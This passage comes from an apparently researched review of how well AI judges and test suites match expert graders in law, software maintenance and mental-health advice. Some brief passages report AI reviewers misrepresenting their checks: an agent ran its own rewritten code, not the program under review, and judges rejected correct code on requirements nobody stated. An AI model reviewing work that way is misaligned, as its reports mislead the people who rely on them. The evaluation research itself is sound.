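On answer 1, the two experts other than Expert A average 7. The judge is two points from that average and Expert A is five points from it, so the judge wins the comparison. It also beats the other two experts on answer 1 and all three on answers 2, 3 and 4. It loses only on answer 5, which every expert considers terrible. The judge therefore beats each expert 4–1, despite giving the one plainly bad answer the same mark as all the others. If the pattern continued over 50 answers, it would win 40–10, a wider margin than the real one in Zurich.

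This happens because a constant mark contains no random error. Suppose each expert's mark is the true quality of the answer plus a random error with variance σ², and true quality varies between answers with variance τ². Averaging two experts halves the error variance to σ²/2. The variances of the two gaps are then

expert's gap: σ² + σ²/2

constant judge's gap: τ² + σ²/2

if the constant mark equals the average quality. So the constant judge tends to win when τ² is smaller than σ², that is, when the answers differ in quality by less than the experts err.

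Fan and colleagues checked for this by testing judges that always gave the same mark, from 0 to 10. None passed, and the best, which always gave 3 or always gave 4, won 50.7% of comparisons. Real judges also gave higher marks to answers that the experts rated higher, so the Zurich judge was not just giving middling marks. GPT-4o's marks had a correlation with the experts' average of 0.92 for English answers and 0.76 for German ones.

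A weaker version of the objection still holds. The experts' marks had an average correlation of 0.70 with one another but differed by about two points out of ten. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.49. Kappa falls below the correlation like this when some markers are stricter than others or use more of the scale. A consistent judge of medium strictness would have an advantage, because its marks would be closer to the average than those of a harsh or generous expert.

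As in HealthBench, the comparison also doesn't distinguish an expert who notices something the others missed from one who is wrong. If two experts give an answer 7 and the third gives it 3 because it relies on a repealed statute, a judge that misses the repeal and gives 7 beats the third expert. Passing shows only that a judge's scores are close to those experts typically give, which is useful to a developer who wants average scores.

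The perfect winning rate is probably a little too high as well, because Fan and colleagues tried twelve judges and ensembles on the same 50 answers and then adopted the cheapest combination with a perfect score.

### Why the two results differ

Both studies used GPT-4o. Used alone on the Zurich answers, it beat two of the three experts by a significant margin, even though its marks averaged about 1.2 points out of ten higher than theirs. The choice of model therefore cannot explain the whole difference. The lack of a reference answer cannot fully explain it either, because Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o a correct legal analysis of the case in twelve points.

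| | Zurich exams | Polish appeal exam |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in the comparison | 50 answers from 32 fields of law | 3 judgments on one case |
| Standard given to the judge | Professor's model answer | Twelve-point analysis and eight weighted criteria |
| Judge | Lowest score from three models | GPT-4o alone |
| Human markers | Three legally trained coauthors | Official examining committee |
| What the humans marked | Match with the model answer | Quality of the judgment by the exam's standards |

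The last row probably matters most. In Zurich, the experts did the same task as the AI judge. They saw its prompt and were told to give 10 for a full match with the model answer and 5 for about half of the relevant content. In Poland, GPT-4o had to do the examiners' job, which included deciding how serious each flaw was.

One of the Zurich questions shows how much a reference answer can help an AI judge. Two people living in Switzerland and one in France sign a contract with an arbitration clause, and one of the Swiss residents wants to bring a case against the other. The question is whether the Swiss statute on international arbitration applies. The professor's answer is that it does not, because the statute requires at least one party from abroad, and Switzerland's highest court counts only the parties to the proceedings, not everyone who signed the contract. A language model concluded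 that the statute did apply, and the AI judge gave its answer 0.2 out of 1. The judge's main criticisms were that the answer cited the wrong article, ignored where the parties lived and left out the court's case law. The professor's answer covered all three points, so finding these faults took careful reading but little knowledge of Swiss arbitration law.

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from South Korean fire-safety law. A member of the public asked the fire agency whether an open-air corridor counts towards a storey's floor area, which affects whether the storey is legally "windowless" and needs extra equipment such as sprinklers. The fire-safety decree says how to classify the storey but leaves the definition of floor area to a decree on buildings, which defines it as the area within the centrelines of walls and columns. A lawyer answering the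 question has to know that the definition is in the buildings decree, but a grader who has the agency's official reply only has to check whether the answer mentions the centrelines. Chae and colleagues, who all work at a graduate school of data science, matched 876 official replies to the provisions behind them. If an AI judge and a human grader agree after both have read the official reply, they may be agreeing about what it contains, which doesn't require either to be an expert.

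Without the reply, the task is much harder. Chae and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions that need two linked provisions, then withheld the one with the crucial detail, so that the correct choice became "cannot be determined". GPT-4o chose it 72% of the time and four other models only 43% to 54% of the time, although all five had scored between 79% and 86% when given both provisions. Further training on legal texts made two of the models better at answering with full information but worse at recognising that something was missing. The study tested models on answering questions, but a judge without a reference also has to notice when information is missing, and if it doesn't, it may well reward a confident guess.

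Calibration also helped in Zurich. Two authors with doctoral-level legal training revised the judge's prompt until its marking satisfied them, though they found the size of the penalties hard to get right. Taking the lowest of three scores then lowered the marks given by over-generous models. Similar steps would probably have brought GPT-4o's marks in Poland closer to the committee's on average. But subtracting 60 points from every judgment would still leave Bielik only five points behind Claude, whereas the committee put it 22 points behind.

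Even the Zurich judge may not work well on other material. When Fan and colleagues tried their judges on answers written by people, the scores matched the experts' scores less well than they had on answers written by models. They attribute this to the prompt, which they had designed for model output.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current judges may do better than it did in Poland. In Zurich, the newer Claude 4 Sonnet won 78% of its comparisons with the experts, against 66% for GPT-4o. But that improvement is in matching a model answer, which GPT-4o already did fairly well when it failed to mark like the Polish committee.

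### Agreement on verdicts, reasoning, statutes and facts

*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on writing appeal judgments from the first court's judgment and any new facts. In China, an appeal court can admit new evidence as well as correct errors of law. A newer AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored the drafts from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, and four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. The table gives Spearman correlations between the AI judge's and the experts' rankings of the drafts (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

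| Dimension | What a high score requires | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The draft upholds or overturns the first judgment, as the real court did | 0.77 |
| Reasoning | The argument deals with the grounds of appeal | 0.71 |
| Legal application | The draft cites the statutes that decide the case | 0.63 |
| Facts | The facts are accurate and include the new evidence | 0.45 |

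The verdict is the easiest dimension to check. The AI judge's instructions require a score of zero if a draft reaches the opposite verdict from the real court, and anyone who knows the real verdict can apply that rule.

Agreement was lowest on facts, where a marker has to notice that a draft has ignored new evidence. This would fit with AI judges being poor at spotting omissions, but the same score also covers invented facts, so the correlation can't show which kind of error caused the disagreement. Yang, Wang and colleagues also don't report how well the four experts agreed with one another. If the experts disagreed about the facts too, 0.45 might be close to the best any judge could achieve.

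More surprisingly, agreement is higher on reasoning than on statutes, though it should be lower if craft is always the hardest thing to judge. This may be because the reasoning score partly depends on the verdict, since a draft that wrongly upholds a judgment can hardly explain what was wrong with that judgment.

Like the consistency scores for the mental-health chatbots, these correlations don't detect inflated marks. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o swapped the committee's first and second places and agreed on the last. That gives a Spearman correlation of 0.5, slightly higher than the figure for facts here, even though GPT-4o's marks were on average 63 points too high. With only three texts, though, this correlation means little statistically.

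### Written norms and matters of craft

Some legal norms are written down. A citation must point to a real provision, often to a specific paragraph, and a judgment needs a date, the parties' names and signatures. Other norms are matters of craft, such as identifying the deciding issue, choosing the facts relevant to it and knowing which mistakes are fatal.

Experts' comments on Japanese bar exam answers suggest that language models pick up the written norms more easily. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), seven experts from a university law faculty, one for each subject, marked 189 answers by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, without an AI judge. The models were given the question alone, the question with sample answers, or the question with sample answers and the relevant statutes. The average mark was 25.6 out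 of 100. The experts chose to comment on 104 answers, and the table shows how many of those drew each complaint.

| Complaint | Question only | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor format, such as fragments in bullet points | 28% | 6% | 6% |
| Missing or wrong statutes | not given | 34% | 17% |
| Weak application of the law to the facts | 36% | 31% | 28% |

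Sample answers nearly eliminated complaints about format, and supplying the statutes halved complaints about citations. Complaints about how answers applied the law to the facts hardly changed. Graders made them about 13 of 36 answers in the first condition, 10 of 32 in the second and 10 of 36 in the third, so chance could explain the small decline. An answer with this weakness may quote the right rule but not show which details of the case satisfy it.

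The percentages are rough because commenting was optional and only one expert marked each subject. All three models are also old, and current ones may apply the law much better. The contrast between the rows is more likely to last than the exact figures. It suggests that a developer can teach a model formatting and citation norms by showing them to it, but that this isn't enough to teach it to apply the law well.

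Checking citations is also relatively easy. Choi and colleagues had one law school graduate look up all 3,016 references to laws and precedents in the answers. About 15% of the references to laws and 67% of those to precedents were false. But citation accuracy was a poor guide to the experts' marks. Given only the question, o3 got 35% of its references wrong and GPT-4o got 12% wrong, yet the experts gave o3 an average of 29.8 points and GPT-4o 16.2. GPT-4o made only 103 references, compared with o3's 681. A judge that mainly penalised false citations could easily have ranked GPT-4o above o3, contrary to the experts.

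AI judges can miss written norms too, even when the model has the necessary skill. In a separate part of the Polish study, Karp and colleagues had models extract formal details from 101 prepared cases, and GPT-4o found the date of the appeal every time. When the same model acted as a judge, it did not mention that Bielik's judgment was dated before the appeal, and none of the twelve points in its legal analysis concerned the judgment's date. Explicitly checking dates, signatures and whether each cited article exists would probably catch many such errors, and lawyers can write these checks into a single rubric for all cases.

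The mistake over Article 107 is harder to handle this way. A rubric could state that relying on the third paragraph instead of the second is a fatal error, but that rule would cover only this case, and a lawyer would first have to work out that the dispute depended on which paragraph applied.

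## Coding: automated grades compared with developers' decisions

Maintainers, the developers responsible for an open-source project, regularly read proposed changes and decide whether to merge them into the official code. An automated grade is meant to predict this kind of expert decision. Most coding benchmarks replace the decision with tests that run the changed program. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of test results with maintainers' decisions.

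### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed the tests

METR used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to that code. The benchmark counts the patch as correct if the changed program passes a set of tests. Because the automated grader was a test suite and not an AI judge, the results show what tests miss but don't directly show what an AI judge would miss.

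Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the problems. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a tool for testing programs). The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. METR assumed they would reject any patch that failed the tests. This assumption seems fairly safe, because when maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one problem.

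Maintainers disagree with one another, as physicians and lawyers do, so METR also had them review 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR then adjusted the results for the AI patches:

adjusted acceptance = share of AI patches accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted acceptance is 50%.

On average, the share of AI patches that maintainers would accept was 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests, or 24.2 points below after adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and that maintainers would accept about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR also roughly estimated the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, at which an agent fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes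 based on the maintainers' decisions.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Dividing by 0.68 gives the true share of good patches only if maintainers never accept a bad one. If they sometimes do, the real gap is larger. But maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already in their projects. That would make 68% too high and the estimated gap too large. The baseline also comes from just 47 patches, so true rates of 55% and 80% are both within the margin of error. The gap would be about 16 points at 55% and 29 points at 80%, so the tests are too generous in either case.

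The 68% also shows that expert reviews can disagree, since the projects had already accepted all of those patches and about a third failed a second review. Much of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches, because the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average. When METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success, the tests still overstated the success rate by a similar amount.

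The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so it's unclear whether the project's standards are unusually demanding or only that reviewer's are.

### Norms, side effects and failures of function

The maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections. METR's categories correspond to three quite different problems.

| Problem | METR's category | What is wrong with the patch | Would better tests catch it? |
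|---|---|---|---|
| Project norms | Code quality | It works, but it is verbose, badly styled or ignores the project's standards | Mostly not |
| Side effects | Breaks other code | It solves the problem but damages another part of the program | Yes, if they cover that part |
| Failures of function | Core functionality | It has bugs or does not solve the reported problem | Yes, if someone thinks of the right case |

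The 24-point gap therefore reflects ordinary bugs that the tests missed as well as unwritten norms. Finding those bugs also takes expertise, since the maintainer has to know which case is missing, but an engineer can then add a test for it. Writing a test for whether a patch fits the way a project does things is much harder.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. They accepted only slightly more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of the rejected ones passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. Test results alone would have shown a large improvement in Claude 4 Opus that maintainers barely noticed, and would have missed much of the improvement they saw in Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

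METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which was lenient because projects often require tests. But the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, a disadvantage because human contributors usually revise their patches after review. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. If so, the agents were able to follow the projects' norms but did not recognize them or give them enough weight. The patches were also small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average, and all five models are now more than a year old.

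### What AI judges reward in code

An AI judge can criticize a patch's style, which a test suite cannot do. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 AI judges could predict which of two pieces of code a developer had chosen. They used about 500 choices from each of three settings: autocompletion, where a tool suggests the next lines in the developer's file; editing, where the developer highlights some code and describes a change; and chat, where the developer types a request and receives two replies.

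| Setting | Best judge's agreement with the developer | Other people's agreement with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Autocompletion | 68% | 83% |
| Editing | 56% | 67% |
| Chat | 67% | 70% |

The best judges scored only 6 to 18 points above the 50% expected from guessing. A different judge scored highest in each setting, and models trained specifically as judges were not reliably better than general ones.

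Mittal and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. Even these figures overstate how well the judges did, because the middle column leaves out pairs on which the judge changed its choice. Claude Sonnet 4, the best judge of autocompletions, gave a consistent answer on only about 72% of the editing pairs.

The last column shows how often a majority of human annotators picked the same output as the original developer. It is based on 30 pairs per setting, so each figure could be off by 13 to 17 points. Autocompletion is the only setting with reasonable evidence that people predict the developer's choice better than the best judge does. In editing, people did not do very well either, perhaps because the choice often depended on something only the original developer knew.

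Mittal and colleagues developed a method called TRACE to find out why judges and developers disagreed. It estimates how much weight each group gives to different criteria.

1. GPT-4o reads pairs of outputs and describes how they differ. Three engineers separately explain which output they prefer in 30 pairs per setting. A language model merges the results into a list of ten criteria for each setting.
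2. GPT-5.1 compares the two outputs in every pair on each criterion. It gives a score of −1 if output A is better, 1 if B is better and 0 if they are equal.
3. The researchers fit a formula that predicts choices from these scores, once for the developers and once for each judge:

   log-odds of choosing B = constant + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + b₁₀s₁₀

Here s₁ is the score on the first criterion and b₁ is its weight. They then subtract the developers' weight from the judge's. A negative result means that the judge gives the criterion too little weight.

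For example, GPT-5's gap for clarity in autocompletion was −0.50. Being the clearer completion multiplied the odds of being chosen, and that multiplier was about 0.61 (e^−0.5) times as large for GPT-5 as for developers.

Across the judges as a group, eight criteria had significantly different weights. Mittal and colleagues discuss the five below. The last column shows how many individual judges had a significant gap in the stated direction.

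| Setting | Criterion | Judges' weight compared with developers' | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocompletion | Explicitness and clarity, such as naming a variable "user_count" instead of "uc" | Too low | 5 |
| Autocompletion | Functional and logical alignment, meaning that the code follows the expected logic | Too high | 4 |
| Chat | Domain-specific detail and technical creativity, as opposed to a generic solution | Too low | 3 |
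| Chat | Code explanation and clarity, meaning detailed explanations of the code | Too high | 4 |
| Editing | Explicitness and clarity | Too low | 2 |

In one autocompletion example, the task was to count, for each day, how many days in a row a stock's price had been no higher than it was that day. One completion handled the first day on a separate line, and the other handled every day in a single loop. The developer chose the version with the separate line, which made the starting point explicit. Of the eight judges that answered consistently, five chose the single loop.

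Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity may depend on context, such as a team's conventions, that the developer has and the judge does not. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their data don't include any team's conventions.

The individual gaps also need some caution. Comparing 13 judges on 30 criteria gave 390 comparisons, of which 35 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 20. The autocompletion results are more convincing because several judges erred in the same direction. But the researchers compared every judge with the same estimate of the developers' weights, so an error in that estimate would shift all the gaps together. The editing result is the weakest because only one judge gave clarity significantly more weight than developers did.

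These developers were users of coding tools who hadn't been selected for their expertise, and they may not have read both options closely. For autocompletion, the researchers kept only cases in which the user took the second suggestion, because some people accept the first without looking at the second. A preference for shorter explanations might come from being in a hurry more than from professional standards. The low agreement is good evidence that AI judges don't predict what users want from a coding tool, but weaker evidence about what the judges miss in an expert's judgment.

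### When judges reject correct code

AI judges can also report faults that aren't there. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models to decide whether short programs met a written requirement. Each program came in a correct and a faulty version.

Asking for more detail made the models stricter. On a set of 164 small problems, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 59% when it also had to explain a rejection, and 73% when it had to propose a fix as well. Across the same three prompts, the share of faulty programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero.

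Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the judges' explanations for these wrong rejections. About 48% claimed a general error in the program's logic, 14% relied on a requirement that nobody had stated, 13% alleged a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where "at most" was needed), and 12% misread the requirement. Complaints about style were rare.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study in November 2026 with six newer models, mostly the smaller versions in their families. Many of the programs labeled correct were wrong. In one of the three benchmarks, the released code defined tests but never ran them, so every program that loaded had passed. Farrag removed programs that failed stronger tests, which left 424 supposedly correct ones, including translations into a second programming language. Further checks found defects in 79 of those.

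| Correct programs rejected | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, after the stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, after the further checks | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Most of the fall is between the first two rows, which use the same labels but different models and some different settings. The last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a judge had rejected. Asking for an explanation and a fix still increases wrong rejections, but by about 2 points instead of 19.

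The judges were sometimes right to disagree with the labels. In one round of checks, Farrag confirmed defects in 39 more programs that at least one judge had rejected. In 29 of them, a judge had identified the actual defect. A judge that disagrees with a human label may therefore have found an error in the label rather than missed something the human knew.

If 10% of submitted programs are faulty, Farrag's lowest rates still imply that about 35% of the rejections under the longest prompt would be of correct code. Stronger models may make fewer wrong rejections. Under that prompt, and before the further checks, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the supposedly correct programs, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. But a coding agent using GPT-6.2 Astra rejected 18% of the correct programs it reviewed, even though it could run code. When it did run something, it nearly always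 ran its own rewritten version instead of the program under review.

These functions were short and self-contained, so there were no project conventions to break. For judgments of larger changes, Farrag cites a study of open-source projects in which developers rejected most comments from AI reviewing agents.

### Are stated requirements easier to judge?

One explanation for these results is that AI judges reproduce stated requirements better than a project's unstated norms. The best evidence for this comes from *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested coding agents on 20 large programming assignments, mostly in C++, from a platform that universities use for teaching. Tests accounted for 80% of an agent's score, and a code review for the other 20%. Scripts checked simple rules, such as a ban on certain libraries. An AI judge checked rules that require understanding the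 code, such as one that a bookstore program must not keep all its main data permanently in memory.

Several people reviewed the same submissions with the same criteria. The judge agreed with the reviewers' majority decision on whether a submission broke an explicit rule 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 49%, so the result isn't inflated by a very common label. Lu, Zhang and colleagues do not say how many submissions or reviewers they used, so the precision of the result is hard to assess.

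The TRACE results can be put on the same scale. Each pair appeared in both orders, so chance agreement was 50% and kappa equals twice the agreement rate minus one.

| Task | Best judge and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules in ProjDevBench | 0.71 | not given |
| Choosing an autocompletion | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Choosing a chat reply | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Choosing an edit | 0.12 | 0.33 |

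The judge does at least about twice as well when someone has written the requirement down, as the explanation predicts. But people agree poorly with one another on two of the three tasks without written requirements, so much of the drop may occur because developers' choices are hard for anyone to predict. Autocompletion is the only task where people clearly seem to have knowledge that the judges lack.

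The comparison has other problems. Deciding whether a program breaks a rule is a different task from choosing between two plausible outputs. The reviewers in ProjDevBench also used the same criteria as the judge, whereas the developers in TRACE chose their own.

Some results do not fit the explanation. The ProjDevBench judge also rated readability, which has no precise rule, and Lu, Zhang and colleagues report that its ratings correlated strongly with the human ratings. In TRACE, GPT-4o gave significantly more weight than developers did to whether an edit followed common coding standards. AI judges can evidently apply many unwritten norms, probably because those norms are visible in the public code that models are trained on.

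A better version of the explanation would distinguish general norms from local ones. A judge can apply the general convention that programmers usually capitalize class names, but it can't apply one project's rule that all warnings go through a particular function unless it is given the surrounding code or the rule itself. Without the local rule, it may fall back on general expectations. This would help explain both kinds of error, since a judge could pass a patch that breaks a local rule and reject another for breaking a rule the project doesn't have. The 14% of wrong rejections that relied on invented requirements fit this account, although they come from older models and partly unreliable labels.

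None of these studies tests the explanation directly. Researchers could test it by giving an AI judge the patches from METR's study, once with the project's norms written down and once without. If the explanation is right, the written norms should help mostly with patches that maintainers rejected for code quality, and less with those that have ordinary bugs.

### Writing a maintainer's standards into the grade

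Since METR's study, benchmark developers have tried to predict merge decisions by having maintainers write down their standards. Google has also produced rubrics for patches, discussed later with other attempts to give judges expert knowledge. The most elaborate example is FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 developers wrote tasks for the 36 projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

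For every task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks some as blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a patch that fails any blocker gets zero, and other patches get a weighted total. The grading combines several methods.

- Tests check that the program behaves correctly.
- The grader runs the agent's own new tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. A test that passes there would not have caught the bug.
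- Scripts check that the patch changes only the files it needs to, sometimes with help from a language model.
- An AI judge checks code quality against instructions that the maintainer has written.

One task asks for a new function, LOG_WARNING, that handles every warning in a program. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used LOG_WARNING for the first line and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same message either way, so a test of the output would pass. But the maintainer had made bypassing LOG_WARNING in this way a blocker. If someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its messages, only the first line will go to the new place.

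An AI judge given this criterion would be applying knowledge the expert supplied, as with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench. Without the criterion, the judge would have to anticipate how the project might change.

Lu, Pan and colleagues report that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro, an established benchmark that relies on tests. The figure comes from their own analysis of agents' attempts. Because it covers the whole grade, including the tests, it doesn't show how often the AI judge applies a quality criterion as the maintainer would. They report no blind review like METR's, in which maintainers decide whether to merge the graded patches, so how well the scores predict those decisions is still unknown.

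Current models still fail many of these tasks. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. According to Cognition, models still struggle to respect unstated constraints, such as reusing a project's existing code, following its conventions and writing tests that catch real bugs. The new version has 43% more blockers and puts more emphasis on thoroughness. For instance, if the instructions mention a bug that also exists in a similar place nearby, the agent should fix both. The tasks are harder than METR's, so these scores can't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed.

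Cognition also found flaws in code that maintainers had accepted. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the change the project merged, and reviewers often found subtle problems with unusual inputs. During one automated audit, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in a project's official code. Past merge decisions are therefore an imperfect standard for a grader, like the faulty labels Farrag found.

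Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, adds a direct check on the grader. Practising engineers wrote 100 tasks with blockers for faults that would make a maintainer refuse to merge a patch. Nearly half of the tasks come with extra patches whose correct classification is known, including valid alternatives, lazy attempts and deliberate cheats. The grader must classify all of these correctly before the task enters the benchmark. A computer can check most of the criteria, so this is again mainly evidence about tests rather than AI judges. The method would also work for an AI judge, but only for faults that the engineer thought to include. A convention that a maintainer cares about but never mentions will probably be missing from both the criteria and the extra patches, and the grader will pass the check anyway.

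## The reasons experts give for their preferences

A maintainer who lists what would block a patch gives reasons before seeing any work. Experts can also give reasons afterwards, by explaining why they preferred one output to another. Researchers can then compare those explanations with an AI judge's.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared experts' preferences with an AI judge's in dietetics and mental health. They wrote 25 questions for each field, which GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo both answered. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their own field and briefly explained why. They also answered two narrower questions about each pair, such as which answer was more accurate or more personalised. GPT-4, acting as the AI judge, did the same tasks.

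The researchers then recruited ten lay raters per field online, who also chose the better answer overall. GPT-4 repeated the task with an expert persona, meaning that the prompt told it to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist.

| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with expert persona and experts | 68% | 64% |
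| GPT-4 and lay raters | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 with expert persona and lay raters | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts less often than the experts agreed with one another, and it agreed most with the lay raters, who had no training. With the persona, it agreed slightly more with the experts and slightly less with the lay raters. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is closer to the lay raters because developers mostly train models on lay people's preferences. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They also don't report the lay raters' reasons, which may have been quite different from GPT-4's.

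The differences are less certain than they look. Every figure for GPT-4 is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that the researchers counted agreements on 25 pairs. If so, the four-point difference with the persona is one pair in each field, and in dietetics GPT-4 agreed with experts on 16 pairs and with lay raters on 20. The researchers report a highly significant gap between experts and lay raters (p < 0.0001), which is consistent with a test that treats all 250 individual choices in a field as independent. But GPT-4 gave only one verdict per pair, so ten people's choices on the same pair are not ten independent tests of that verdict. When counted by pairs, the gap could easily be due to chance in either field alone (p of about 0.2 and 0.1) and is borderline significant when the fields are combined.

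### What the experts mentioned and GPT-4 did not

The explanations are more informative than the percentages. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues read them all and sorted them into themes.

Experts often objected to harmful advice. One psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it used a couple of vague symptoms to tell the reader what condition they probably had. GPT-4 did not flag serious problems of this kind, and it also missed gaps that the experts noticed. For example, another psychologist pointed out that an answer described a therapeutic approach without directing the parent to a professional, which implied that parents should carry it out themselves.

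The experts' explanations and GPT-4's both cited clarity, but with different meanings. One dietitian preferred an answer because it was better organised and used "milk" instead of the less accurate "dairy". GPT-4 tended to treat the more detailed answer as clearer. A psychologist, by contrast, praised a short answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which case more information could cause needless worry. To give that reason, the psychologist had to imagine how a particular person would react.

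The experts did not always prefer shorter answers either. Another psychologist preferred the more thorough of two answers because it explained how cognitive behavioural therapy can change a person's response to anxiety. The experts wanted detail when it helped the reader, while GPT-4 cited it as a merit less selectively.

GPT-4 came closest to the experts on features that are easy to see in the text. Like them, it often favoured answers that told the reader to consult a dietitian or a mental-health professional. It also sometimes favoured a positive tone.

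The experts often brought in facts from outside the text. For example, a dietitian called an answer misleading because carbohydrates alone do not necessarily increase the risk it described. GPT-4 mostly restated details from the question or the answers. In the ibuprofen example, an explanation like GPT-4's might correctly praise answer A for giving the dose and advising the patient to take the drug with food, but not mention the kidneys.

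Matching verdicts can hide this difference. When asked which answer was more accurate, GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time, its highest figure in that field, although it seldom identified the inaccuracies that experts described. But this figure is uncertain, because two narrower questions on each of 25 pairs, spread over five categories, leave only about ten answers per category. The persona's largest effect is uncertain for the same reason. It lowered agreement with the psychologists about clarity from 70% to 40%, a change on about three pairs.

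Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues do not count how often each theme occurred, and they illustrate the themes with quotations from the experts but none from GPT-4. GPT-4 was limited to two or three sentences per explanation, so it may have been able to give more reasons than it wrote. It is also an old model.

### Newer judges

The closest later study, *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), also collected experts' reasons. In it, 100 mental-health professionals rated answers to 100 real questions from a counselling forum. Three language models and a human therapist had answered each question. Five professionals rated each answer, explained their ratings and copied out the passages they objected to. Nine AI judges, including GPT-5, received the same criteria.

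Most of the judges gave higher scores than the professionals. For toxicity, which covered harmful, stigmatising or dismissive language, all nine gave the best possible score throughout, even where professionals had raised concerns. The researchers also collected the sentences that at least two professionals had flagged and checked whether the judges flagged them too. Most judges found none of the sentences flagged as toxic or factually wrong. Some judges found a few of the sentences flagged for giving medical advice without authority.

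In a second test, the judges were told which fault to look for and given a definition and an example of it. Ten professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke six faults, such as recommending a particular drug or speculating about symptoms, and nine models answered them. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached an F1 score of only 0.50, and GPT-5 reached 0.49.

These scores are close to what a judge could get without reading the answers. The rates that Li, Yao and colleagues report imply that professionals found the fault in about 26% of answers. A judge that always said "yes" would have an F1 of about 0.42, and one that always said "no" would be right 74% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5. At least in this field, telling a judge which fault to look for was not enough to make it match the professionals' judgments reliably.

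*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) points to the opposite conclusion. In the study, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 marked chatbot replies to distressed people on Reddit. The rubric described nine behaviours in three groups: soothing the person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's own view of what happened and who was to blame. Two clinically trained raters marked 60 of the replies, and about three lay raters marked each one. The table shows weighted kappas.

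| Raters compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max and experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lay raters' average and experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| The two experts with each other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

Here the judges agreed with the experts more closely than the lay raters did, the reverse of GPT-4's result. The lay raters missed 12 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both experts had marked. These misses matter because a reply can sound kind while confirming a person's worst interpretation of events. Lay raters found replies written in the role of a friend about as helpful as those written in the role of a therapist, although the friend replies contained more endorsement.

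The judges' higher kappas for endorsing do not mean they outdid the experts, because averaging two experts removes some of each one's noise, as Chi and colleagues point out. The judges also had a rubric listing which behaviours to look for, whereas GPT-4 had to determine on its own what made one answer better. Both the models and the task changed, so the study cannot show which made the difference.

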